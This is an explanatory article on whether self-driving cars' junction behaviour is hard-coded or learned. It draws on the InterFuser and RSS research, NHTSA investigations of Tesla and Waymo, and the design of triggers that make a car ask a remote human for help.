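InterFuser was also inconsistent. In one merging test, five runs from the same starting point produced a safe wait, a safe merge and two kinds of crash. Variation in the simulator's sensor data may explain some of this, though a real car's sensor data varies too.

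The autopilot also crashed in some cases that were easier than ones it had passed. For example, it merged safely when the stationary vehicle ahead was 240 metres away, but crashed in one run in five when the vehicle was 280 metres away. Engineers therefore could not test this network only on the hardest case and assume it was safe in easier ones, as they often do with other systems.

Li and colleagues also found problems with the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking on which developers had already scored these four systems. A car's score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. Running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8, so a car that finishes its route but runs three stop signs gets about 51 out of 100. The ranking also doesn't separate crashes the car could have avoided from those it couldn't.

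These results don't show that learned autopilots are worse than hand-written ones. The earlier study also found serious defects in all four modular systems. The learned ones were slow research systems, with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 m/s, and the researchers warn that low speeds can hide faults. The tests are also weak evidence about Tesla's or Waymo's current software, which has had far more data and development.

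### Putting a formal rule inside a learned policy

A safety module like InterFuser's acts after the network has made its choice. Wang and colleagues argue that such a module makes the car's actions less continuous and its driving worse, because it holds the network's output to limits that the network did not take into account. They instead built the conditions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal method for collision avoidance, into the decision itself.

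The software gives the car five possible actions: pass, stop, creep forward, approach the junction braking late, or approach it braking early. Human drivers brake late when they expect the view to open up. Braking early shows other drivers that the car intends to yield. In the basic policies, the car may pass only when the RSS conditions hold for every conflict zone before the next stop line.

For each action, the software simulates many possible futures. These include different intentions for the other drivers and "phantom" vehicles that might be hidden from view. It summarises the results as measures of risk, progress, comfort and politeness, and combines them:

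```
Q(action) = w_1·f_1 + w_2·f_2 + … + w_n·f_n + b

f_1 … f_n   the measures for this action
w_1 … w_n   how much each measure counts
b           a constant
```

The car takes the action with the highest total. Training sets the weights and the constant so that the action closest to what a human driver did in the recordings gets the highest total. The list of actions, the measures and the RSS conditions are hard-coded.

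In an invented example, passing scores 0.9 for progress and −0.5 for politeness, while stopping scores 0.1 and 0.4. With a weight of 1 on progress and 2 on politeness, passing totals −0.1 and stopping totals 0.9, so the car stops. An engineer who finds the car too timid can see immediately that the politeness term caused the stop, which would be impossible with millions of weights.

In simulation, the learned policy was more human-like than the alternatives and balanced efficiency, comfort, perceived safety and politeness better. The proof of safety has the same limits as RSS. The method also needs a detailed map and a list of detected vehicles. A vehicle missing from that list can still invalidate the decision, unless it is in an area the software already treats as hidden.

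### Full Self-Driving at junctions

The largest public record of a learned system's mistakes at junctions comes from an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA opened the investigation on 7 October 2025 and gave its reasons in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). At that point it had 58 incident reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

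Many of the reports concern red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that did not stop fully, did not stay stopped, or failed to detect and display the signal correctly. In six further reports, filed under an order requiring companies to report certain crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car appeared to stop completely before driving on.

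Other reports describe cars that turned into oncoming lanes, went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some drivers said they had no warning of what the car was about to do.

Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the problem was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but NHTSA didn't say how. Tesla might have corrected a map, retrained the network or added a rule. A fix at one junction doesn't show that the network will handle a similar layout elsewhere.

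By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Complaints had risen from 44 in October. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, but that figure included 14 reports from other sources.

These counts are not a rate, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with the system on. Drivers may also misremember whether the system was engaged, and many violations probably go unreported. NHTSA also asked how the software responds when the map and the cameras conflict, and for a timeline of each crash that includes how the system classified the traffic signal. The answers could show whether a car misclassified a red light as green or detected red and drove through anyway.

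Ott reports that Tesla has argued it tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Investigators accept that the driver is responsible, but are examining whether the system's unexpected moves leave an attentive driver enough time to prevent a violation.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. That month, according to NHTSA (2026), the company had 8,313 records from a keyword search to review by hand, many of them unrelated to traffic violations. The regulator extended several deadlines. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the last known extension, gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its accounts of the individual crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall, a closure or a move to the next stage since then.

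A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on. The crash resembles the cases above but may not belong with them, because it is unclear whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system.

### Negotiation, hidden errors and the case for a check

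The main argument for learning is that people negotiate at junctions in ways that are hard to write down as rules. Google's car stalled in 2009 because its rules were written for drivers who stop completely. A network trained on data from drivers who edge forward can learn to do so at a speed that is normal in their city, without an engineer setting that speed.

But a network that copies human drivers may still negotiate poorly with other traffic. If half the recorded drivers assert themselves and half hold back, a network that averages them may advance just far enough to confuse other road users, as with the 3 mph stop. The recordings also show how other road users responded to a human driver, and those users may respond differently to the network. Reinforcement learning lets a car try its own moves, but only against simulated drivers, who may be more patient or predictable than real ones.

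The evidence that learned policies negotiate better is promising but indirect. Isele, Cusumano-Towner and Wang, each working with colleagues, report good results in simulation. None of their studies ran a direct test, which would compare how often learned and hard-coded software get into standoffs at real four-way stops.

The main objection to learned policies is that engineers have more trouble finding and ruling out their errors. InterFuser's results support this, since it failed some easier tests after passing harder ones. Faults in written rules can be hard to find too, but an engineer can usually correct one without altering the rest of the driving. Retraining a network to fix an error at one junction can change its behaviour at others.

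Supporters of hybrid designs reply that engineers don't have to understand a network to limit it. Suppose a hand-coded check rejects every path that enters a junction on red. If the check works and has the right information, the car will obey the light whatever path the network proposes. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the check, which is much smaller than the network.

This check would help with a car that stops at a red light and then sets off too early, but only if the software still detects red. If the software mistook the light for green, the check would approve the path. It is also unclear whether InterFuser failed at the yield sign because its module allowed too little room or because the module had poor information about the other vehicle.

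A second source of information reduces this weakness. Suppose the cameras miss one crossing vehicle in 1,000. A check that uses the same camera data misses it too, so the risk stays at one in 1,000. If the check uses radar that also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both miss the same vehicle only once in a million cases. But if the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the cameras miss, perhaps because a lorry blocks both, the figure is one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.)

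Tesla relies mainly on cameras. In a separate case, NHTSA is examining how well Tesla's system recognises when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions have reduced what the cameras can detect. NHTSA moved the case to the more advanced "engineering analysis" stage in March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

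A check can also be too strict. If it requires a perfect view and a large gap, it may reject every path the network generates and leave the car waiting at the line, as a cautious written rule would. If it rejects a path when the car is halfway across the junction, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Engineers therefore also have to write a safe alternative to the rejected path, and the right alternative depends on where the car is when the path is rejected.

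## Deciding when the car should ask for help

A car can ask a human what to do when its safety check has rejected every proposed path. This is one of eight common triggers, and some can occur much earlier. Companies rarely publish their triggers, so the last column of the table below describes common engineering practice.

| Trigger | Example at a junction | Usually hard-coded or learned |
|---|---|---|
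| Leaving the operational design domain | Rain becomes heavier than the system's limit | Hard-coded |
| Sensor fault | A camera stops sending images | Hard-coded |
| No progress | The car has stood at the line for 20 seconds | Hard-coded |
| No acceptable plan | Every path fails the safety checks | Hard-coded, though a network may propose the paths |
| Disagreement between models | One network's output is "go" and another's is "wait" | Learned, with a hard-coded threshold |
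| Unfamiliar input | The scene is unlike anything in the training data | Learned, with a hard-coded threshold |
| Predicted failure | A network estimates that the car is likely to make a mistake | Learned, with a hard-coded threshold |
| Required confirmation | The traffic light has no power | Hard-coded, though a network detects the dark light |

### How the triggers work

Engineers usually define the limits of the operational design domain with lists and numbers, such as permitted streets, maximum rainfall and top speed. Waymo relied on such limits in spring 2026, after one of its robotaxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might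 be unable to cross. Waymo had no permanent fix for this behaviour yet, so it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps to keep its cars away from floods. Every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

The simplest check for a sensor fault counts missing data. If a camera should deliver ten images a second, an engineer can have the car ask for help after five fail to arrive. This check misses a camera that has mud on its lens or has frozen on a single picture, because both keep sending images. The car can detect a frozen camera by comparing successive images, but it usually needs a trained network to judge how much the mud has reduced the view.

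A progress timer has to ignore ordinary waiting. Otherwise, a car with a 20-second limit would ask for help at every 90-second red light. Engineers can avoid this by starting the timer only once the software decides the car may go, but then a car that mistakes a green light for red will wait without asking for help, because its timer never starts.

If the car asks for help only when none of its proposed paths passes the safety checks, it has already run out of options. An engineer can make it ask earlier, say when fewer than ten of its 200 proposed paths pass, but it will then also ask at junctions that are merely tight.

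Engineers measure disagreement by training several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and comparing their outputs. In an invented example, five networks each choose a speed for entering a junction. At an ordinary four-way stop, they choose 4.8, 5, 5, 5.1 and 5.1 mph, and the variance (the average squared distance from their mean) is 0.012. When a police officer is standing in the road, they choose 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 mph, and the variance is 6. If the car asks for help when the variance is above 1, it asks only in the second case. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they learned from the same recordings.

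An unfamiliar-input detector compares the scene with the training data. For example, it can take the list of numbers the network uses to represent the scene and measure its distance from those of the nearest training examples. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous. A carnival float parked beyond the junction may be unlike any training example and cause no difficulty. A familiar street can also be dangerous, for example when a van hides a cyclist.

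A failure predictor instead learns from trips on which something went wrong. For a required confirmation, the company decides that a human must approve the car's decision in certain situations, and an engineer writes that as a rule. The rule doesn't use any estimate of difficulty.

### When a request is worth its cost

Whatever the trigger, a request takes a worker's time and may hold up traffic. A simple decision rule weighs this against the harm that the car might otherwise do:

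```
ask if   p · C > c

p   probability that the car makes an error if it continues alone
C   cost of that error
c   cost of asking
```

Suppose, again using invented figures, that an error costs $2,000 on average and a request costs $4. The car should ask whenever the probability of an error exceeds 4/2,000, or 0.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, continuing alone has an expected cost of $20, so the car asks. At 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is $2, so it drives on.

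In this form, the rule assumes that the human is always right. If the human errs with probability h, asking only reduces the chance of error from p to h, and the condition becomes (p − h) · C > c. With p at 1 per cent and h at 0.5 per cent, asking saves $10 and is still worthwhile, but if h is 0.9 per cent, it saves only $2 and is not. Human error matters particularly with remote workers, because they see the junction through the car's own cameras and may have no better view than the software does.

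The cost of asking also rises when many cars ask at once, because each waits longer for an answer and blocks the road in the meantime. If that raised the cost from $4 to $30, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and the car should resolve more cases alone. If an engineer has fixed the threshold in advance, it won't change with the cost.

p is the hardest quantity to obtain. A network can output a number between 0 and 1, but engineers have to compare it with what happened on past trips before treating it as a probability. If the network outputs 0.001 in cases where the car errs once in 100, the rule gives an expected cost of $2 instead of $20, and the car drives on when it should ask for help.

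Many triggers don't calculate p. An engineer who sets a progress timer to 20 seconds has made a rough judgement that, by then, further delay is worse than a request for help, though she may never have put a figure on how bad either is.

### Why most requests can be unnecessary

Suppose that a car needs help at 1 junction in 1,000, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of these junctions but also goes off at 1 per cent of those the car could have handled alone (its false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 junctions, the detector produces on average 0.95 necessary requests and 9.99 unnecessary ones (0.01 × 999), so under 9 per cent of its roughly 11 requests are needed.

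The detector has 999 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to catch a real problem, however accurate it sounds. It may still be well worth having. The table below compares it with a more sensitive setting, using the costs from the previous example. It assumes that the car always errs when it needs help at a junction but doesn't ask, and that the human always answers correctly.

| Per 1,000 junctions | Catches 95%, false-alarm rate 1% | Catches 99%, false-alarm rate 5% |
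|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10.9 | 50.9 |
| Share of requests that are needed | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Cost of requests, at $4 each | $44 | $204 |
| Cost of missed cases, at $2,000 each | $100 | $20 |
| Total cost | $144 | $224 |

With no detector, the one difficult junction would cost $2,000, so either setting is a large improvement. The less sensitive setting is cheaper here, but if an error cost $10,000, its total would be $544, compared with $304 for the more sensitive one. The share of unnecessary requests is therefore not enough to judge whether a car asks too often.

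False alarms add up when a car has several triggers. If eight independent triggers each had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, at least one would go off at 7.7 per cent of the junctions where the car needed no help (1 − 0.99⁸). The table does not show how false alarms affect workers. A worker who sees ten harmless proposals for each dangerous one may start approving proposals out of habit, and would then be more likely to approve the dangerous one.

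### What Waymo and May Mobility disclose

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before they proceed. Waymo says it set up these confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. It published this account after a blackout in San Francisco, when so many cars requested checks that some answers came late.

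Under the decision rule, such a protocol might make sense at first but less so later. A company with a few dozen cars can answer every request quickly, and it has little evidence of how well the cars handle dark signals. As the fleet grows, a burst of requests becomes harder to answer quickly, and thousands of successful crossings give the company more reason to trust the software. Waymo says it is now refining the protocols to match its current scale.

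Part of that refinement is to give the cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross more decisively. Waymo hasn't explained how this changes a request, but a calculation shows one way it could. Suppose a network detects every dark signal but also reports 1 lit signal in 10,000 as dark. If only 1 signal in 10,000 is normally dark, then a report of a dark signal is wrong about half the time, and the car has good reason to check. During a blackout that has darkened a third of the signals, the same report is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. (The error rate and the normal share of dark signals are invented.)

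The word "occasionally" implies that the cars don't ask for help at every dark signal, so some further condition must determine when they do. It could be a network's estimate of risk, a written list of difficult junctions, or a threshold for how much of the crossing road the car can see. The first would be largely learned and the other two largely hard-coded. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but it did not say how often they asked for help.

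Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, but its reply also leaves unclear how the cars decide to ask. A company might write such requests into policy or set a very low threshold on a learned estimate of error.

May Mobility, which runs self-driving minivans, has said that its vehicles ask a human before they go beyond pre-approved behaviour. This sounds like a hard-coded limit, but it could also describe one that is partly learned. If the company keeps a list of allowed manoeuvres, and crossing a solid line to pass a stopped lorry isn't on it, the vehicle has to ask however safe the manoeuvre looks. But the company may instead have approved any path that a trained network scores above a certain value. The statement also doesn't explain how the software recognises that a planned path is outside the approved range.

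### Tesla's confirmation at every traffic light

Tesla once used a much simpler confirmation, which the driver gave. In April 2020, it released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to drivers in the United States. The car slowed for every traffic light it detected, including green ones, and displayed a red line where it would stop. The driver had to press the accelerator briefly or push down the gear selector to continue.

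A network detected the traffic light, but a hard-coded rule required the driver to confirm, however certain the network was. Nearly every request at a green light was therefore unnecessary by the standard of the false-alarm example. Each request took little effort to answer, since the driver was already supposed to be watching the road and only had to press a pedal. Tesla told drivers that the feature would be conservative at first and behave more naturally as the company learned from its fleet.

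Tesla soon relaxed the requirement at green lights. In October 2020, it began giving a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving for city streets, which crossed junctions and made turns without asking the driver to confirm. The driver's task changed from approving each crossing to noticing when the car was about to make a mistake. In version 12, an end-to-end network later took over the driving, but the driver still had to supervise.

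The 2020 rule would have made some of the red-light violations that NHTSA is investigating less likely. It required the driver's confirmation before a car that had stopped at a red light could move again, so the driver would have had to make the mistake too. The rule did not help when the car failed to detect the light, and Tesla warned at the time that the feature might not stop for every traffic control.

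### Learning to predict failures

Researchers have tried to replace fixed conditions with a network that learns when a car is likely to fail. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained one network to predict a human driver's steering and speed from camera images. They then trained a second model to predict from the scene how far the first network's predictions would differ from what the driver did. A large predicted difference meant a difficult scene, in which the car could warn its driver early. The experiments showed that these failures were not random and that a model could learn to predict them.

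The network can differ from the human driver without making an error. If the driver turned left at a junction and the network chose to go straight on, both may have been safe. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used a more direct signal in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, training a model on recordings of earlier disengagements to learn which patterns tended to come in the seconds before one. They called the method "black box" because it did not need access to the inner workings of the driving software.

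Disengagements have their own drawbacks as training data. A nervous safety driver takes over in situations the car would have handled, and the model learns to treat those as failures. If the driver misses a mistake that happens to do no harm, the recording counts as normal driving. The data also become outdated. Once engineers have improved the car's left turns, a model trained on last year's disengagements may keep asking for help with them.

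Published accuracy figures for predictors of this kind can be misleading, because researchers often test on a set in which failures are far more common than on the road. Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 per cent of both failures and normal sequences. If 1 junction in 1,000 needs help, the model produces about 151 requests per 1,000 junctions, and only about 1 in 177 of those requests is necessary.

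The value of an early warning depends on how the car uses it. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), a car warned two seconds before a junction has 28 metres left. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 24.5 metres to stop, so it has barely enough room to stop before the junction and then ask for help. Two seconds would be far too little for a remote worker to study the scene while the car was still moving.

### Learning when a human would step in

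Human-gated imitation learning trains the driving network and searches for a trigger in the same process. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) introduced a version of it in *HG-DAgger*. The network drives while a human expert watches. When the expert judges that the car is getting into an unsafe situation, she takes the wheel and drives until it is safe again. The network then trains on her actions before it drives again. This provides recovery examples, which are scarce in ordinary recordings, because the expert starts from wherever the network has put the car.

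The researchers trained several networks together and used the disagreement among them as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the expert took over, and at the end of training they set a threshold equal to the average of the last quarter of these values. With 40 takeovers, for instance, they would average the last ten, when the networks were closest to their finished form. The threshold could serve as a trigger for asking for help. Engineers chose the formula for it but did not set its value directly.

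The expert has to watch constantly during this kind of training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes software that decides when to request the expert's help. The researchers trained a network to imitate the human's decisions to intervene. Its output is high where the driving policy departs from what the human would do and falls as the policy improves, so requests become less frequent. In simulated tasks, including driving, the researchers reported a 40 per cent improvement in the human effort spent on takeovers and in learning efficiency over an earlier method based on uncertainty. These results are from training and don't show how often a finished car on a public road would fail to ask for help when it needed it.

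In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to control false alarms in robots without any examples of failure. Their method raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are highly uncertain. They set the thresholds for unfamiliarity and uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs only a modest number of successful runs.

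In the simplest version of this method, an engineer records 99 successful trips and notes the highest alarm score on each. She then sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of those scores. A new successful trip has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold if it takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones. That guarantee no longer holds if the company starts driving in a new city or in snow. It also covers only false alarms, so a car that is about to fail may still score below the threshold.

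### The car that did not stay stopped

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account of a collision on 8 May 2026, from the filing for recall 26E087. A Waymo robotaxi arrived at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

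The software's mistake was to act as if the instruction had ended when the officer went out of sight.

Most of the triggers in the table would probably have missed this. A progress timer would not have gone off if the car moved before the limit. If the junction looked clear, a path across it could have passed the safety checks. Networks working from the same sensor data might all have indicated that the way was open. The decision rule would also have failed if the software estimated the probability of an error from the same incomplete view. A required confirmation would have worked if Waymo had made the car ask before leaving any junction where an officer was directing traffic.

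An engineer could also write a rule that keeps the instruction in force:

```
HELD      an officer has signalled this car to stop
          the officer signals it to go              -> GO
          the officer has been out of view for T    -> ASK
ASK       stay stopped and contact a remote worker
          the officer signals it to go              -> GO
          the worker confirms that it may go        -> GO
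```

In both states, the car stays where it is until somebody releases it. The time T prevents it from waiting forever if the officer has left. If T were one second, every passing lorry would trigger a request. Thirty seconds would avoid most of these requests, and since the car is standing still, the longer wait would only delay it. The rule would still hold the car for no reason if a network misclassified a pedestrian's wave as a command.

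AutoSpies's summary of the filing doesn't mention a request for remote help, and neither does Engadget or the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is therefore unclear whether the car asked for help, or whether Waymo's software was meant to ask in such a situation.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the delay partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Waymo began updating the software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The recall appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo told Engadget the recall would "strengthen" how its cars handle such junctions, which could mean a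 written rule like the one above, a retrained network or a new reason to contact a remote worker.

Waymo had dealt with a similar fault before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo issued a remedy, but cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The causes may differ from the May crash's, but in both cases a car obeyed an instruction to stop and then moved while the instruction still applied.

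Missed requests are harder to find than unnecessary ones. Every request leaves a record, and a worker can mark it as unnecessary. A car that should have asked but didn't may leave no sign of it unless it crashes or somebody complains. In the earlier example, 1 junction in 1,000 needed help and the detector missed 5 per cent of those, so engineers reviewing ordinary crossings at random would have to examine about 20,000 to find one miss.

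## Telling whether a behaviour was hard-coded or learned

When a robotaxi stops for a police officer or a school bus and then moves off too early, a bystander cannot see whether a hand-written rule or a trained network made it go. An outsider can still narrow the possibilities with four checks. It helps to split the behaviour into steps first, because engineers may have hard-coded one step and trained another. A car that waits for a school bus, for example, has to detect the bus, decide to stop and decide when to leave.

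### Four checks, in order

The first sources to check are documents, and published code is the best of them, because anyone can find the lines in Autoware that hold a car at a stop line for a set time. A recall filing is also useful because US law requires it, and it often gives versions, dates and conditions. A company's blog post is weaker evidence because the company chooses what to describe. All of these can mislead. Code may contain a clear rule whose input comes from a neural network, and a filing may describe what a feature is for without explaining how it works. If a company writes that its software "determined" something, the word could refer to a coded rule or to a neural network.

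Next, change one quantity in small steps and see whether the behaviour flips at a single value. If a car always asks for help after 20 seconds at the line and never after 19, an engineer probably typed in the 20. A learned policy often changes more gradually, but training can also produce a steep change. Suppose a network's probability of stopping the car depends on the approach speed:

```
P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(v − v0)))

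v    approach speed
v0   speed at which the car stops half the time
k    steepness of the change
```

The probability climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 4.4/k. If k is 2 per mph, the range is 2.2 mph and an observer can see the change. If k is 20 per mph, the range is 0.22 mph, and someone with a speed gun accurate to 1 mph could not tell the network from a hard-coded rule.

A rule can also look learned. Suppose a rule stops the car for any pedestrian within 20 metres, and a network estimates the distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The car then stops for 84 per cent of pedestrians at 18 metres and 16 per cent of those at 22 metres, so an exact rule looks like a gradual preference. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

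The next step is to change something that should not matter, such as the colour of the waiting cars. A rule responds only to the conditions its engineer listed, but a network may have learned an accidental pattern. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports one in a research model, where a car close ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because such cars often appeared near a junction or a light in the recordings.

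Behaviour that stays the same when irrelevant context changes is weaker evidence of a hard-coded rule, because learned networks can ignore context too. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from another model, its internal activity did not change. Irrelevant context can also affect a hard-coded rule by changing its input, for example if a shadow across a stop sign prevents a network from recognising the sign.

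The last clue is how the company fixed the behaviour. If it switched off a named function, engineers had probably written that function. If it collected new recordings and retrained, the fault was probably in a network. But engineers can also put a written rule around a learned fault, or retrain a detector that was feeding bad information to a sound rule. Some fixes bypass the faulty part. For example, the tighter weather limits and new maps that NHTSA recorded for Waymo's flooded-road recall would keep cars away from deep water whatever had made them drive into it.

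One reason to read the documents before testing the car is to learn which quantity to vary. An observer who hasn't read them might test the car at dozens of speeds when the handover actually depends on the speed limit of the side road.

### Tesla's rolling stop

That condition comes from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which describes a function called "rolling stop". It let cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla introduced it in October 2020. A car rolled through only if all seven conditions in the table held. The right-hand column is an inference from common practice, since the filing does not cover it.

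| Condition in the filing | Likely source of the information |
|---|---|
| The driver has enabled the function | A stored setting |
| The car is approaching an all-way stop | A map, or a network that recognises signs |
| The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | A speed sensor |
| No relevant moving cars are near the junction | A detection network |
| No relevant pedestrians or cyclists are near the junction | A detection network |
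| The car has enough visibility on the approach | A calculation from camera data |
| Every road into the junction has a limit of 30 mph or less | A map |

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. A program with seven tests joined by "and" behaves this way. A network that copied human drivers might also learn to roll only when the junction was empty, but it would be unlikely to follow the 30 mph condition, because a driver often can't see the speed limit of the side road. The 5.6 mph limit converts to 2.5 metres per second, a round number that an engineer might well have typed.

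The remedy also suggests that the behaviour was hard-coded. After meeting NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, Tesla decided on 20 January to disable the function. It planned to do this on all 53,822 affected cars through a software update starting in early February, and its description of the remedy mentions no retraining.

A setting alone would have been weaker evidence, since an engineer can also use one to switch between two trained networks. Combined with the list of conditions, the exact limits and the remedy, it is strong evidence that engineers wrote the rolling stop as an option. If a network missed a cyclist, though, the fifth condition would be wrongly met, and the car could roll through in front of her. The word "relevant" also doesn't specify how the software decided which road users counted.

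An observer at the roadside would have found the function hard to identify, because a network trained on drivers who roll through stop signs could produce the same 4 mph crossing. To discover the speed-limit condition, the observer would have had to compare a junction that had a 35 mph approach with others that differed only in their speed limit.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall is harder to classify, even though the company explained the fault in some detail in its December 2025 filing with NHTSA. Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and move it off while the bus still had its stop arm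 out.

A simple rule, invented for illustration, shows how this could happen:

```
move off if   p · B > S

p   estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus
B   penalty for blocking a bus
S   penalty for passing a bus that has its stop arm out
```

Let B be 10 and S be 4. If the old prediction software puts p at 0.2, the left side is 2 and the car stays. If the new software puts p at 0.6 in the same scene, the left side is 6 and the car goes, although the rule is the same. Engineers could retrain the prediction network until p falls. They could also raise S to 12, and then the car would never move off for this reason, because p cannot exceed 1 and so the left side cannot exceed 10.

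Waymo said that, after the remedy, its software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. That sounds like a change to S, but it could also describe the result of retraining. Waymo's engineers found the fault and developed the change in October, and the company began installing it on 5 November, which left enough time to edit a rule or perhaps retrain part of a network. The same release contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so an outsider could not attribute a change in the cars' driving to any one of them.

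Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, but reports of violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry is a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked, and covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

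Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. In an invented example, if there were 20 violations in the two months before an update and 30 in the ten months after it, 60 per cent would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The real rate would also depend on school holidays and how many miles the fleet drove.

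The violations could have continued after the correction even if the behaviour was hard-coded. An engineer can correct a rule by editing it, but the corrected rule still fails if a network does not detect the bus's flashing lights. Engineers may also have written the correction too narrowly, or the later violations may have had a different cause.

Some evidence suggests that the cars passed school buses for more than one reason. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases since May 2025, and Waymo's explanation cannot account for any that happened before the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone counted 20, though the two may have used different periods or criteria. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*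 (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and then passed it after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Changing the car's priorities would not have corrected the worker's answer.

A failed fix is weak evidence that a behaviour was learned. Suppose an observer starts with even odds, and that 30 per cent of fixes to written rules fail, compared with 50 per cent of fixes by retraining. One failure then raises the probability that the behaviour was learned from 50 to 62.5 per cent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3)). These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for self-driving cars. The best-supported explanation of the original fault is a mixture of hard-coded and learned behaviour, in which a feature that engineers had designed acted on a changed prediction. Waymo has not said which parts of the feature or the prediction were learned.

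### A car that asks for help at a dark signal

A robotaxi that stops at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power may contact a remote worker before it crosses. The public evidence about such requests is mainly Waymo's own account of its confirmation checks, which supports different conclusions about whether each step was hard-coded or learned.

| Step | Evidence | Most likely reading |
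|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the signal is dark | Common practice | Learned, because the car has to interpret camera images |
| Treating the junction as a four-way stop | Waymo's statement | Hard-coded, though a network could learn it from examples |
| Asking a worker to confirm | Waymo calls this a protocol | Hard-coded |
| Asking at some dark signals but not others | Waymo says it happens "occasionally" | Unknown |

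An observer could try the threshold and context checks on the last step by filming many crossings at one dark junction and noting whether the cars pause longer when a lorry blocks their view. But she couldn't tell which pauses involved a worker, because a car stopped for eight seconds may be waiting for an answer or for a gap in the traffic. If she moved to another junction, the traffic, the view and the mobile signal would all change at once, so she couldn't tell which of them had affected the pauses.

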